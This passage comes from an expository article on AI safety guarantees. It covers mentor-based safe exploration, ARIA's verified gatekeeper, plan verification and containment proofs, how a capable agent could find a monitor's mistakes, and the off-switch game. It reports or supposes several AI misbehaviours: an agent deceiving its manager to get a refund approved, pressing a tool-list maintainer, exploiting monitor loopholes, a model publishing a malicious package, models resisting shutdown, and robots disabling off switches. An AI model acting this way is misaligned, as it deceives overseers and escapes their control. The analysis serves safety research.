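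For a trillion rounds, the same calculation gives a loss of at most 0.5%, with random questions in 0.1% of rounds. The familiarity test adds relatively few questions because each answer covers a whole neighborhood of similar states, and a limited range contains a limited number of neighborhoods. The total loss and the total number of questions keep growing, but more slowly than the number of rounds.

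With n numbers describing each state, both bounds grow roughly like T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). Leaving out constants and logarithms, this gives:

| Numbers describing a state (n) | Questions in the first million rounds | Rounds before questions fall to 10% of the total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32,000 | 10^4 |
| 2 | 100,000 | 10^6 |
| 10 | 534,000 | 10^22 |
| 100 | 934,000 | 10^202 |

These are upper limits, and a real agent might need far fewer questions. But describing the state of a company's software takes many more than 100 numbers, so the theorem allows an agent working on that software to ask a question in almost every round. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and say the algorithm is not ready for practical use. They suggest that collecting examples beforehand could considerably reduce the number of questions.

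### What the mentor and the agent must be able to do

The guarantee is relative to the mentor. If the mentor has a 99.9% chance of avoiding catastrophe in each round, an agent that matches the mentor perfectly still has a 63% chance of causing a catastrophe within 1,000 rounds. In their paper on avoiding catastrophe, Plaut and colleagues say that high-stakes applications need a mentor who is almost always safe, and that it may be better to drop the application if no such mentor exists.

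Knowledge must also carry over between similar states, which is called local generalization. A 3 mm spot on an X-ray usually means about the same as a 3.1 mm spot. If the risk jumped at 3 mm, the agent would need a description of the X-ray that treats the two as dissimilar. Plaut and colleagues prove that without local generalization, avoiding catastrophe is impossible even with a very simple class of mentors. In their proof, one small range of situations needs a different action from all the others, a single wrong choice there is fatal, and the agent asks the mentor for help too rarely to find the range.

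Such jumps are common in software. The command that deletes a test database may differ by only a few characters from one that deletes the live database, as the PocketOS incident showed. A familiarity test that compared the text of the two commands would treat the second as familiar and let the agent proceed. The theorems require a test that never makes this error, but reliably detecting unfamiliar inputs is still an open problem.

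The agent must also observe its state correctly. If it mistakes the real internet for a simulation, as Claude Mythos 5 did, the situation may look familiar and give it no reason to ask.

Finally, the mentor's answer must arrive before the agent acts. In ordinary online learning, the correct answer comes afterward and improves the next attempt, but that is too late if the agent has already made a mistake it cannot undo. A car at 20 m/s travels 100 m while a mentor thinks for five seconds. Unless the environment pauses while the mentor answers, the agent needs a safe way to wait, which is the kind of backup policy that the mentor was supposed to make unnecessary.

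The theorems also assume an agent that asks whenever its algorithm requires it, but language-model agents often don't. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks. One task in each pair was sound, and the other had a single flaw, such as a missing detail or conflicting evidence, that should have made the agent refuse or ask. A pair counted only if the agent handled both tasks correctly, so an agent that always acts or always refuses would score zero. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, succeeded on 59.5% of pairs, and 13 of the 17 succeeded on fewer than half.

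Some agents recognized the problem only after they had acted. For example, they canceled a flight before checking whether a suitable replacement existed, then told the user that the rebooking had failed. Liu and colleagues found that agents' ability to hold back was largely independent of their ability to complete tasks. Newer models have replaced the ones they tested, but this result is a reason to doubt that general progress alone will solve the problem. A monitor outside the model could require the agent to ask before acting, instead of leaving that choice to the agent.

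### Exploring without a mentor

As the number of AI systems grows, giving each one a human supervisor may become impractical. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) replaces the mentor with the option of safely doing nothing. In each round, the agent either abstains, which earns 0, or follows an existing policy that works in familiar situations but may be disastrous elsewhere. The policy's reward is at most 1 and has no lower limit, but it changes by at most L per unit of distance between situations.

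The reward is positive in the most familiar situation, so at distance r from there it cannot be lower than −L × r. The agent can therefore try the policy slightly outside familiar territory, where a mistake can do only limited harm, and abstain wherever the evidence shows harm. If every situation is far from familiar, every experiment risks too large a loss. Liaw and Plaut prove that in that case no algorithm can guarantee an average loss that shrinks to zero, and they conclude that the agent should always abstain. Their method also fails for a moving car, which has no safe way to do nothing.

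Older work defined safe exploration as preserving the agent's ability to return. In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) give the example of a novice flying a model helicopter, who at first keeps it so low that it would land safely if switched off at any moment. They call an exploring policy δ-safe if some return policy would bring the agent home with probability at least δ after a recall at a random time. This resembles the definition of a recoverable state, with home as the safe set, but it requires a minimum probability of return instead of certainty.

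The agent must be able to use the same return policy in every world it considers possible. Suppose the way home is the upper path in half of those worlds and the lower path in the other half. A way home exists in every world, but the agent doesn't know which path it is, so it has to guess. Moldovan and Abbeel also show that a list of safe states is not enough when safety is a matter of probability, because taking a risk once may be acceptable even if taking it repeatedly is not.

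Deciding whether any δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in general. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore use a stricter condition that a computer can check quickly. The calculation starts from a belief about which worlds are likely, and the guarantee may not hold if that belief is wrong.

An agent needs to check both that a step is safe and that it can return afterward. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) compares several ways for a simulated rover to explore the ground around a crater. Without the return check, the rover soon reached a spot with no safe path to its next target. With only the return check, it judged every place reachable and took unsafe routes. With both checks, it explored more than 80% of the area it could safely reach.

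### Why thorough exploration leads into traps

An agent without a mentor might instead try to learn everything eventually. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) proves that this ends badly. It studies agents that are guaranteed to eventually act as well as possible from whatever situation they have reached, in any world whose probabilities a computer could calculate.

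Such an agent has to keep trying everything. Suppose it presses an unmarked button ten times, gains nothing and never presses it again. In some possible world that fits its experience, the eleventh press brings maximum reward forever. The agent would fail in that world, so it must press again to meet the guarantee, and the same reasoning applies after every later press.

If each try destroys the agent with probability ε, its chance of surviving k tries is (1 − ε)^k, which approaches zero as k grows. At 1% per try, the agent has about a 5% chance of surviving 300 tries. It can avoid eventual destruction only if destruction becomes impossible. Cohen and colleagues call that incapacitation, because an agent that cannot do anything dangerous has lost much of its ability to act.

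The proof assumes that the agent is not on course for nearly maximum reward forever. Its main limitation as a prediction about real systems is that it covers only agents that cannot rule out any computable world in advance. People don't jump off roofs to find out whether they can fly, because they already know enough about falling. An agent with similar knowledge can stop exploring once the danger outweighs the likely gain. Whether it stops in time depends on someone getting its initial beliefs right.

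### Delegating the dangerous choices

Cohen and colleagues recommend leaving exploration to a mentor. Their agent, Mentee, hands control to the mentor more often when it expects to learn more from doing so. In the long run, Mentee performs at least as well as the mentor, and its probability of handing over control falls to zero. The guarantee measures performance from the agent's current position, so it does not count opportunities the agent has already lost.

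Kosoy designed an agent that can become better than its advisor. The advisor must never enter a trap, and must take the best long-term action with at least some small probability. (*Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* describes an earlier version of the theory, in which the best action had to be the advisor's most likely choice.)

The agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses about the world and the advisor. It acts alone only if the advisor might take the same action under every hypothesis the agent still considers plausible. Since the advisor never enters a trap, such an action should be safe. Otherwise, the agent lets the advisor act and drops any hypothesis that becomes too unlikely given what it observes. If the advisor opens the left door, the agent can discard world B and need not ask about those doors again.

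For an agent that plans about H rounds ahead, regret grows like H^(3/4) and the number of delegations like H^(1/4). When H is a million, H^(1/4) is only about 32. But the limit on delegations also grows at least as fast as N^(3/2), where N is the number of hypotheses. With 1,000 hypotheses, this factor raises the limit from about 32 to about a million, or one delegation per round. The theorem also requires a finite number of states, but in most real settings an agent never sees exactly the same state twice.

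### Plans the mentor does not understand

In all the methods with a mentor, the agent learns what is safe from the mentor's behavior, though this knowledge could also come from an explicit model of the world that experts have audited. Learning from behavior is an advantage in surgery or driving, where experts can act safely without being able to write down every danger. It is less clear what a mentor can contribute when the agent is more capable than the mentor.

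Much depends on what the agent asks its mentor. Plaut and colleagues' agent in effect asks what the mentor would do in its situation. The mentor can answer without knowing anything about the agent's plans, and the agent learns to act much as the mentor would. But the theorem guarantees only that the agent will perform about as well as the mentor, so it offers no guarantee to a company that wants an agent to do what none of its engineers can.

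Such a company would more likely have the agent make a plan and ask a person whether it is safe, which is a harder question. Cohen and colleagues point out that a mentor may avoid some very dangerous sequences of actions only because they are complex and unfamiliar, and may be unable to recognize them as dangerous. For example, an engineer who has to move a database might copy it, check the copy and only then delete the original. If an agent proposes 400 commands that do the job in a tenth of the time, the engineer may approve them because each one looks ordinary, and none of these theorems covers that kind of approval.

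Kosoy's agent can outperform its advisor using only actions that the advisor might take, but the advisor has to be safe in every state, including those that only a more capable agent would reach. Suppose an agent spends months rebuilding a company's software until no engineer understands it, then asks an engineer for the next step. The engineer may not know which commands would bring the system down. This could happen even if the agent had asked before every risky step, if each step looked reasonable at the time. A designer could add every state that the advisor no longer understands to the failure set, but would then have to measure the advisor's understanding while the agent works.

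## A verified gatekeeper for powerful AI

When an agent becomes more capable than its mentor, the mentor's behavior no longer shows which of the agent's plans are safe. A mathematical model of the world, audited by experts, might show this instead. The AI could act only if a proof showed that, according to the model, its actions were unlikely to cause harm. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out the general design. In the same year, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public research funder, started the Safeguarded AI program to build and test it.

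The case for the design begins with the limits of testing, which can find faults but cannot show that none remain. Dalrymple and colleagues note that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. They compare AI with bridge building, where about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but a better theory of engineering later cut the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade. The comparison favors the proposal a little, because bridge engineers had to understand loads and materials, while engineers of a general-purpose AI would also have to understand its effects on people.

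### World model, specification and verifier

The design has three parts:

- The *world model* describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world. It does the work of the dynamics model N(s, a), but can also attach probabilities to outcomes.
- The *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable, so it takes the place of a written failure set.
- The *verifier* produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of failure, showing that the AI meets the specification if the world model is right. Other people can check the result.

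Dalrymple and colleagues grade the possible versions of each part. World models range from a trained simulator that nobody can interpret, through causal models that experts have fully audited, to models proved consistent with the laws of physics. The highest grade needs no world model, because the specification must hold in every possible world. Verifiers range from informal tests to a proof short enough for a person to read. In their view, only the top three of the 11 verifier grades provide a strong guarantee.

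AI would do most of the work. Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, the ARIA program's first thesis, called the arrangement a "gatekeeper":

1. AI systems of roughly human ability draft the world model and the specification, and human experts audit every change.
2. Another AI system, possibly far more capable than any human, searches for a proof that the controller meets the specification.
3. A small program, itself formally verified, checks the proof.
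4. The controller goes into use only if the proof passes.

Nobody has to trust the AI that finds the proof, because a wrong proof fails the check.

A single proof that covers every situation may be too hard to find. Dalrymple names black-box Simplex, which checks each action as the system runs, as one alternative. In Dalrymple's version, the verifier only has to show that the backup would still "very likely" be able to bring the system to safety, which is weaker than requiring every possible outcome to be recoverable.

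A later version of Dalrymple's *Safeguarded AI* makes the backup policy an explicit goal. The backup should meet the specification in more situations than the main controller, even if it performs the task less well. This version also relaxes the standard of proof by accepting some estimates that are certain to be right only with unlimited computation, provided that training includes a deliberate search for failures.

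### A limit of 1 in 10,000

The first thesis includes a sample specification for an AI controller. In words, it is

P(at least one person comes to harm if the AI acts, but would not have if the AI had done nothing) < 10⁻⁴.

Let ω be a scenario that specifies how everything unknown turns out, including the weather, equipment failures and other people's choices. The world model runs twice with the same ω, once with the AI in control and once with the AI doing nothing. The scenario counts against the AI if someone who is harmed in the first run is unharmed in the second. Suppose the model generates a million scenarios for a power grid. If 60 of them count against the AI, the estimated probability is 0.006% and the controller is within the limit, but 150 would put it over the limit.

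Comparing the two runs excludes accidents that the AI did not cause. If a storm brings down a power line and injures the same person in both runs, the scenario does not count.

The formula does not let benefits offset harm. Suppose an AI plans a vaccination campaign for ten million people, and the vaccine saves thousands of lives but causes a serious reaction in one person per million. Almost every scenario then includes somebody who would have been fine without the campaign, so the AI fails. The formula is lenient about the scale of harm, though, because it counts a scenario with a million victims no more than a scenario with one.

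The formula also does not define how long a scenario lasts. If each one covers a day, a controller that barely meets the limit has a 3.6% chance (1 − 0.9999³⁶⁵) of causing such harm within a year. Dalrymple presents the formula as an example, and a real specification could include a time period and weigh the number of victims.

### Doing nothing as a baseline

Comparing an AI with doing nothing is reasonable while the AI is new and people or other machines can still do its job, but misleading once people depend on it.

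Suppose an AI has balanced a region's electricity supply for five years, and the grid company has dismissed the operators who used to do it. In the region, 500 people rely on electrical medical equipment at home. If the AI does nothing, the power fails and all 500 are harmed. Suppose instead that it runs the grid carelessly and harms 100 of them. None of the 100 counts under the specification, because the power failure would have harmed them too. The controller therefore meets the specification easily, although a competent operator would have protected everyone.

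An AI that stops working also meets the specification. Its two runs are identical, so the probability of additional harm is zero. A backup policy of switching the AI off therefore passes automatically, even if people depend on the AI. Dalrymple and colleagues recognize this danger, noting that nobody can safely disable a self-driving car's controller while the car is moving. They call for a trustworthy backup system that can bring the car to a safe state, but the sample formula does not distinguish a safe shutdown from a dangerous one.

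A better baseline for the grid would be the backup policy itself, such as conventional software or a team of operators who keep the power on. The 100 victims would then count, because the backup would have protected them. ARIA already preferred applications with an existing controller, so researchers could compare its performance with the AI's, and the same controller might serve as the safety baseline. The grid company would have to maintain that backup, which costs money even if the AI never fails.

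### Modeling a complicated world

Dalrymple and colleagues anticipate the objection that the world is too complex to model accurately. Their first answer is to include the uncertainty in the model. Engineers can estimate a probability for some events, such as the failure of a component, but may have no good basis for doing so for others, such as what a stranger will do next. This second kind of uncertainty is called Knightian uncertainty. The model can represent it as a set of possible behaviors, and the verifier must then show that the specification holds for every behavior in the set.

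This is an attractive way to account for people because it doesn't require predicting what they will do. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of human behavior could be both accurate and easy to interpret, and note that such a model would itself be a human-level AI.

Choosing which reactions to include in the set is hard. For a robot passing a pedestrian, engineers can assume a maximum walking or running speed and still leave the robot room to act. For an agent that sends messages, the set of all possible reactions includes somebody misreading any message and doing something disastrous, so the verifier would block every message. To exclude implausible reactions, engineers would need the knowledge of people that the set was supposed to make unnecessary. The car-following rule had the same problem, because it required a limit on how hard the car in front could brake, but a regulator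 can measure braking.

Dalrymple and colleagues also answer that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model only makes them explicit. They argue that if nobody can build a model accurate enough to show that an AI meets a specification, then presumably no other method can ensure it either. Explicit assumptions are an advantage, since a regulator can dispute a stated number but not a developer's general confidence. But some methods assume much less than others. Disconnecting a test agent from the internet works without a model of either, provided the connection is the only way out. If a full world model is impossible, it may still be possible to guarantee narrower rules.

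### What a dangerous plan implies about models

The most worrying scenarios involve an AI that can reliably carry out complicated plans. In their most interesting reply to the objection, Dalrymple and colleagues reason that if an AI is powerful enough to be a serious danger to humanity, it must be possible to build sufficiently accurate world models.

If the world were too chaotic for anyone to model, an AI could not follow a long plan to take control of it either. But a model good enough for planning may not be good enough for a proof. A planner has to predict only the course it has chosen, and it can choose one that runs through the most predictable parts of the world, while a verifier has to cover everything the AI might do. A planner can also correct its course when something unexpected happens, but a proof has to account for such events in advance.

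Even if there is an adequate world model, it may exist only inside the dangerous AI. In Dalrymple's first thesis, the systems that write the world model have roughly human ability, while the controller may be far more capable. The controller's internal model could therefore include effects that the audited model leaves out.

An AI can also do harm without a reliable plan. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package after reasoning that the internet it was using was probably simulated. A gatekeeper would also have to prevent accidents of this kind, but Dalrymple and colleagues' argument is about deliberate loss-of-control scenarios, so it doesn't show whether anyone can model such accidents.

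### How small model errors accumulate

Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for how errors in the model weaken a proof. Suppose the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and the verifier has proved that the AI meets the specification for n steps according to the model. The AI will then meet it in the real world with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

With an error rate of 1 in 10,000 per step (ε = 0.0001), the formula gives:

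| Number of steps | Guaranteed probability of meeting the specification |
|---|---|
| 100 | 99.0% |
| 1,000 | 90.5% |
| 10,000 | 36.8% |
| 100,000 | Less than 0.01% |

After 10,000 steps, or 83 minutes at the braking-car example's rate of two checks per second, the proof guarantees only about a 37% probability of safety. The actual probability could be much higher, because a wrong prediction doesn't always lead to harm, but nobody could rely on a higher figure without further evidence.

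A guarantee of 99.99% over 10,000 steps, which would match the limit in the sample specification, would require an ε of about 1 in 100 million. Testing could hardly confirm such a low rate, because 95% confidence would require about 300 million independent steps without a model error, or almost five years of testing at two steps per second.

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest deploying an AI for a limited time and verifying it again before it continues. If engineers divide the 10,000 steps into 100 runs of 100 steps, each run has a 99.0% guarantee, but the guarantee for all 100 runs together is still 37%. Verifying again raises the combined guarantee only if it uses a better model.

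A more promising remedy, which they also recommend, is to compare the model's predictions with what happens and switch to the backup when they differ. If this catches 99% of model errors in time, the effective error rate falls to 1 in a million and the guarantee over 10,000 steps rises to 99.0%. The backup must then work in situations that the main model got wrong, so its proof must rely on weaker assumptions.

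The formula also assumes that the risk of a model error stays below ε whatever the AI does. An AI that optimizes hard may break this assumption without intending to. If the model wrongly predicts that some unusual action is safe and profitable, the AI has a reason to choose it, so errors that would be rare if actions were chosen at random can become common.

### Objections to formal verification

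Dalrymple organized ARIA's program around three objections. Skeptics held that nobody can formally specify safety in the real world, that an AI trained to satisfy such a specification could not compete economically, and that nobody would use it even if it could compete. ARIA planned to answer each objection with a demonstration.

Dalrymple and colleagues concede that "harm" is hard to specify because the term is vague and has disputed cases. Engineers could specify a measurable substitute, but an AI that optimizes for the substitute may satisfy it while causing harm that the substitute does not measure. They reply that most other approaches to AI safety also need a precise statement of what the AI should do. They expect AI to help by drafting specifications and finding cases where two drafts conflict. They also note that a system can have a clear specification even if its parts do not. For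 example, a collision is easier to define than correct recognition of every object on a road.

Another objection is that attackers have broken into formally verified systems through hardware that the proofs did not cover. Dalrymple and colleagues propose extending the proofs to chips and sensors. That would make the model even larger, and each new layer would add its own assumptions.

Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) object in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* that no single check can establish that a language-model agent is safe, because the necessary information arrives at different times. In their example, a caregiver asks a robot to visit three rooms. A check of the instructions can establish that the plan respects rest periods, but finding out that one room is closed for a medical procedure requires current information, and confirming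 that the robot is keeping to a safe speed requires monitoring it as it moves.

This objection is strong against a single proof before deployment but weaker against black-box Simplex, which checks again before every action. Bensalem and colleagues raise another objection, which applies to both. They point out that methods for correcting an agent's actions usually require known dynamics, and they argue that the environments of language-model agents don't meet this requirement. The proponents can answer only that AI will help people build better models.

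Bensalem and colleagues still propose guarantees, with a separate check at each of the three stages and a probability attached to each guarantee. If each guarantee holds with a probability of 99%, all three hold with a probability of at least 97%, even if their failures are related. Estimating those probabilities as conditions change remains an open problem.

ARIA avoided the hardest cases when it chose its applications. In its first thesis, it looked for problems that were "known in principle", meaning that scientists broadly agree on how the system works and can measure it. The problems also had to be "predictable in principle", meaning that tiny differences in starting conditions would not overwhelm the forecast. Candidates included electricity grids, supply chains and mobile phone networks. These are sensible choices for a first demonstration, but success with them would be little evidence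 that the approach could handle a diplomatic crisis, where there is no agreed theory and each side hides information.

Even a suitable application takes a lot of work to model. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page describes a team that interviewed more than 80 people in the pharmaceutical supply chain and then built a library of mathematical models of its processes.

### ARIA's change of course in 2026

In May 2026, Ammann redirected the program toward tools for formal verification, with cybersecurity as the first application, in its second thesis, *Safeguarded AI*. ARIA canceled the part that was to train AI systems for the gatekeeper and moved that part's £18 million to the tools. The canceled part was also supposed to answer the economic objection by showing in simulation that a controller with proven safety bounds could outperform controllers without them.

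Ammann gives two reasons: AI had advanced faster than ARIA expected when it wrote the first thesis, and timely international agreement on using gatekeepers, on which that thesis depended heavily, had become less likely. Dalrymple had hoped to convince governments and companies to use the most advanced AI only inside systems with quantitative guarantees until the world could defend itself against rogue AI. He thought they might agree if the restriction lasted less than 15 years and preserved more than 5% of the economic value of unrestricted AI. The program now aims to make society more resilient instead, for example through software that is harder to attack.

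Neither reason implies that world models are impossible, and the second thesis keeps much of the original design. It still mentions a limit on harm relative to doing nothing, and still describes systems with a main controller, a monitor and a backup controller that engineers certify as a whole. But these are now later applications, and the program ends in 2027.

Cybersecurity is a natural place to start because engineers can specify software much more precisely than society. Ammann cites an earlier program by DARPA, the US military's research agency, in which formally verified software withstood sustained attacks by expert testers, including on a crewed helicopter. The work required for such proofs used to rise steeply with the size of the software, but AI can now do much of it, so the verifier is probably the most achievable of the three parts. Ammann expects human attention to shift to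 the specifications and assumptions, since a proof checker cannot establish whether those are right.

### Checking a plan before the agent acts

In *SOTERIA*, He, Desai and colleagues (2026) built a system that applies formal rules to an agent's actions instead of the whole world. It verifies the agent's plan before the agent uses any tools, then monitors every tool call.

One of their rules lets an airline agent cancel a booking only after checking that the passenger has not yet flown. Formally, every call that cancels a booking must come after a call that checked the same booking and found no completed flights. Another rule requires the refund amount to come from the booking record, so the agent cannot make it up. Both rules concern only the sequence of calls and the data passed between them, so a program can check them without understanding the conversation.

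The plan is a kind of flowchart that shows which tool the agent will call in each situation. The verifier checks that each call satisfies the tool's requirements, that the plan cannot get stuck, and that every path through it obeys the rules. In He and colleagues' example, a plan looks up a booking and cancels it if the customer made it within the past 24 hours. The verifier rejects this plan because it never checks whether the passenger has flown.

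The agent can still depart from a verified plan, so the monitor blocks any call that would break a rule. The agent can then use the plan to find another way to continue, an option many guardrails don't provide. If the plan contains no alternative, the agent has to rely on its own reasoning, so recovery is not guaranteed.

He and colleagues tested Soteria with four models on 207 tasks. These are the results for Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest of the four:

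| Type of task | Completed without a guardrail | Completed without a guardrail or a violation | Completed with Soteria, no violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline service | 64.0% | 52.0% | 88.0% |
| Retail service | 53.5% | 46.5% | 90.4% |
| Long tasks with files and documents | 30.2% | 11.6% | 18.6% |

Soteria prevented every violation with all four models, while no competing system exceeded 93% compliance on any set of tasks. Opus completed fewer of the long tasks with Soteria than without a guardrail, but it broke a rule in most of the ones it completed without a guardrail.

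The monitor was responsible for most of the compliance. In airline tests with Gemini 3 Flash, verifying the plans reduced violations only from 27 to 24, adding reusable sub-plans brought them to 22, and the monitor brought them to zero. Plan verification, however, can enforce rules about what an agent must do later, such as reading a file back after writing it. A monitor cannot check this when the agent writes the file, but the verifier can check that every successful path through the plan includes that step.

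The perfect score shows that Soteria enforces the rules as written, since the monitor blocks violations of the same formulas that define compliance. Those formulas may not match the company's policy. A language model drafted them, and people spent a few hours checking them for each of the three sets of tasks. He and colleagues still found wrong and missing rules when they audited the results, and corrected them. Their proofs also assume that each tool works as described.

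### Proving what an agent's software will allow

*Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) proves properties of the software that carries out an agent's commands, instead of relying on a backup plan. The proof treats the AI as a procedure that can return any command, and shows that the software will never carry out a forbidden one. It therefore holds however capable or hostile the AI is, as does the proof for backup controllers. It also needs no prediction of how the world will respond, so it comes close to the highest grade for world models, which is needing no model.

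They applied the method to PocketFlow, a small program for running agents, with an interface that offers only four kinds of action. They proved that the agent can read files only inside its workspace, use only tools on an approved list, and take no more than a set number of steps. A group of language models wrote the formal specification and proof, and an automatic checker verified each part in 1.2 to 2.5 seconds.

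The guarantee depends on everything the agent does to the outside world passing through the verified software, a condition Moon and Varshney call effect exclusivity. A flaw in the operating system could open another route, so they recommend isolating the agent's computer as well. The list of permitted actions also has to be narrow. If it includes "run any command", the proof still holds but provides almost no protection.

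A proof can also be valid without restricting the agent. In one test, the language models used a template for safety rules that did not match the program they were verifying. One version left the relevant field blank, so a rule about everything in that field was automatically true, and the proof passed every check. People therefore have to confirm that each rule applies to something, even if AI writes the proofs.

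### Rules about what words mean

The two systems can enforce many of the rules that a company would want, but they cannot enforce rules about the meaning of a message or its effect on the reader:

| Rule | What a program needs in order to check it |
|---|---|
| Read files only in the workspace | The file's location |
| Check for completed flights before canceling | A record of earlier calls |
| Take the refund amount from the booking | A record of where the number came from |
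| Read a file back after writing it | The whole plan, or the record at the end of the task |
| Cause no harm that doing nothing would have avoided | A model of the affected part of the world |
| Do not deceive or manipulate anyone | The meaning of the message, the truth, and the reader's likely reaction |

Suppose an agent may email only its own manager and must have the manager's approval for refunds above $500. The agent falsely tells the manager by email that the legal department has agreed to a $5,000 refund, and the manager approves it. The agent has emailed a permitted address, obtained approval and applied the refund to the correct booking, so a monitor enforcing those rules would not intervene.

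A company could add a rule that the agent must check the legal department's records before saying that the department has agreed. That would catch this lie, but not a true statement that leaves out the department's objections. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss a similar problem with chatbots that give harmful advice. A formal rule against such advice would require a very detailed world model, while a rule against advice that the AI "believes" to be harmful would require a reliable way to read its beliefs.

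Moon and Varshney explicitly exclude deception and manipulation from their guarantee and leave them to methods that work on the model itself. Protection against these harms therefore depends again on how the model has learned to behave, a dependence their proof was designed to avoid. Manipulation can also weaken the rules the software does enforce. If an agent is allowed to write to the person who maintains its list of approved tools, it can try to persuade that person to add one. If it succeeded, the proof would remain valid, but the agent could do more.

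## Shutting down a capable agent or replacing it with a weaker one

Switching an agent off seems to avoid the hardest parts of building a verified gatekeeper, since nobody has to define harm or model the world to cut the power. This makes shutdown attractive for test agents, whose internet access Anthropic suspended in October 2026. It is less clearly a good backup for an agent that can interfere with its own switch, or one that banks and hospitals rely on.

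### When capability matters

The Simplex proof holds for any task policy, so a more capable agent can break the guarantee only by finding something that the proof's model omits or by affecting the monitor or the backup. For example, it might discover an unexpected side effect of a permitted command or persuade the person who controls the switch not to use it.

Capability matters because it makes such gaps easier to find. Suppose a monitor wrongly approves one harmful action in 1,000, and its errors are independent. If an agent proposes a single harmful action, the chance of approval is 0.1%. If the agent searches through 5,000 harmful candidates, the chance that the monitor would approve at least one is

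1 − 0.999^5000 ≈ 99.3%.

To keep that chance down to 1%, the monitor could wrongly approve only about one harmful action in 500,000.

An agent can exploit a monitor's mistakes without intending harm. If breaking a safety rule is the quickest way to finish a task, a search for the best permitted action will tend to find actions that the monitor permits by mistake. Similarly, Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated*, notes that running many copies of an agent in parallel makes a good solution more likely, but also makes it more likely that one copy will exploit a loophole.

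In practice, a monitor's errors are rarely independent. A monitor that detects one version of a harmful command may also detect 5,000 rewordings of it, so trying them all would gain the agent little. If the agent has to submit every candidate, the monitor can hand control to the backup after ten proposals, which limits the chance of a wrong approval to about 1%. But an agent that can predict the monitor's decisions can search privately and submit only the action that will pass.

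### The off-switch game

Alan Turing suggested in 1951 that people might keep intelligent machines in a subservient position by "turning off the power at strategic moments". Some researchers see no reason for an AI to resist this unless someone programs it to protect itself. Others, including Stuart Russell, reply that almost any goal gives an agent a reason to resist, because it cannot achieve the goal once it has been switched off.

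*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) turns this dispute into a problem with a definite answer. A robot considering an action can take it at once without consulting its human overseer, switch itself off, or defer to the overseer. If it defers, it announces the action, and the overseer either allows it or presses the off switch. The robot's goal is to do what is best for the human, but it is unsure whether the action is good.

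Suppose the action is worth 10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −10 otherwise. Acting at once is worth

0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2,

and switching off is worth 0. A perfect overseer would allow the action when it is good and stop it when it is bad, so deferring would be worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. If the overseer makes the wrong decision with probability p, deferring is worth

0.6 × 10 × (1 − p) − 0.4 × 10 × p = 6 − 10p.

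Deferring is therefore better than acting only if p is below 0.4. The robot has a reason to keep its off switch because it learns something about the action from the overseer's decision. It would learn nothing from being switched off by a random event such as lightning, so it would prefer to prevent that.

The robot's confidence changes the result. With these payoffs, deferring is better only if the overseer is less likely to be wrong than the robot:

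| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of deferring if the overseer errs 10% of the time | Overseer's error rate must be below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 5 | 40% |
| 80% | 6 | 7 | 20% |
| 90% | 8 | 8 | 10% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 8.9 | 1% |

At 99% confidence, the robot does better by disabling the switch, even though its only objective is the human's good. Disabling the switch is sometimes the right decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the child an off switch. But an overconfident robot would ignore a competent adult for the same reason.

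The robot has more reason to defer when a bad action would do more harm. If a bad action is worth −1,000 instead of −10, acting at 99% confidence has an expected value of −0.1, compared with 7.9 for deferring to the same overseer. The robot then keeps its off switch, provided it has estimated the possible harm correctly.

For a robot whose beliefs about the action's value follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring is better than the best alternative by

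Δ = σ² × (overseer's responsiveness) − |μ| × (probability of being overruled).

Responsiveness is the average rate at which the overseer becomes more likely to allow an action as the action's true value rises. The first term is what the robot gains from the overseer's knowledge, and the second is what the robot would lose if the overseer overruled it at random.

### Objections to relying on uncertainty

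Making a robot less sure of itself could lead it to defer more often, but would also make it less useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this loss of usefulness grows when the robot has more actions to choose from. They conclude that designers should represent the robot's uncertainty accurately, because an overconfident robot is hard to correct and an underconfident one is ineffective.

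Uncertainty is also not always enough. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that a robot never disables its switch if the human is fully rational. If the human's reasoning is limited, uncertainty is necessary for the robot to leave the switch alone, but the proof does not show that it is sufficient. The paper also warns against building AI systems on learned models that ignore uncertainty.

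Another difficulty is that the overseer is the robot's only source of information in the original game. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources might disable the switch, investigate, and decide for itself. The better the robot is at finding things out, the less reason it has to defer. Suppose the robot in the first example can run a test that is wrong 5% of the time, while the overseer is wrong 10% of the time. Relying on the test is worth 6 − 0.5 = 5.5, compared with 5 for deferring.

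The off-switch game's most serious limitation for backup controllers is its assumption that the robot wants what is best for the human. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) formalizes the game but keeps this assumption, and also the assumption that both players know the probability distribution of the action's value. Engineers want an off switch mainly in case they have given the agent the wrong goal or beliefs. An agent that pursues something other than the human's interests has no reason to value the overseer's opinion and may lose a great deal by being switched off.

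AI models have resisted shutdown in experiments. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) cites this research as a reason to prepare for losing control of an AI system.

### Corrigibility and safe interruptibility

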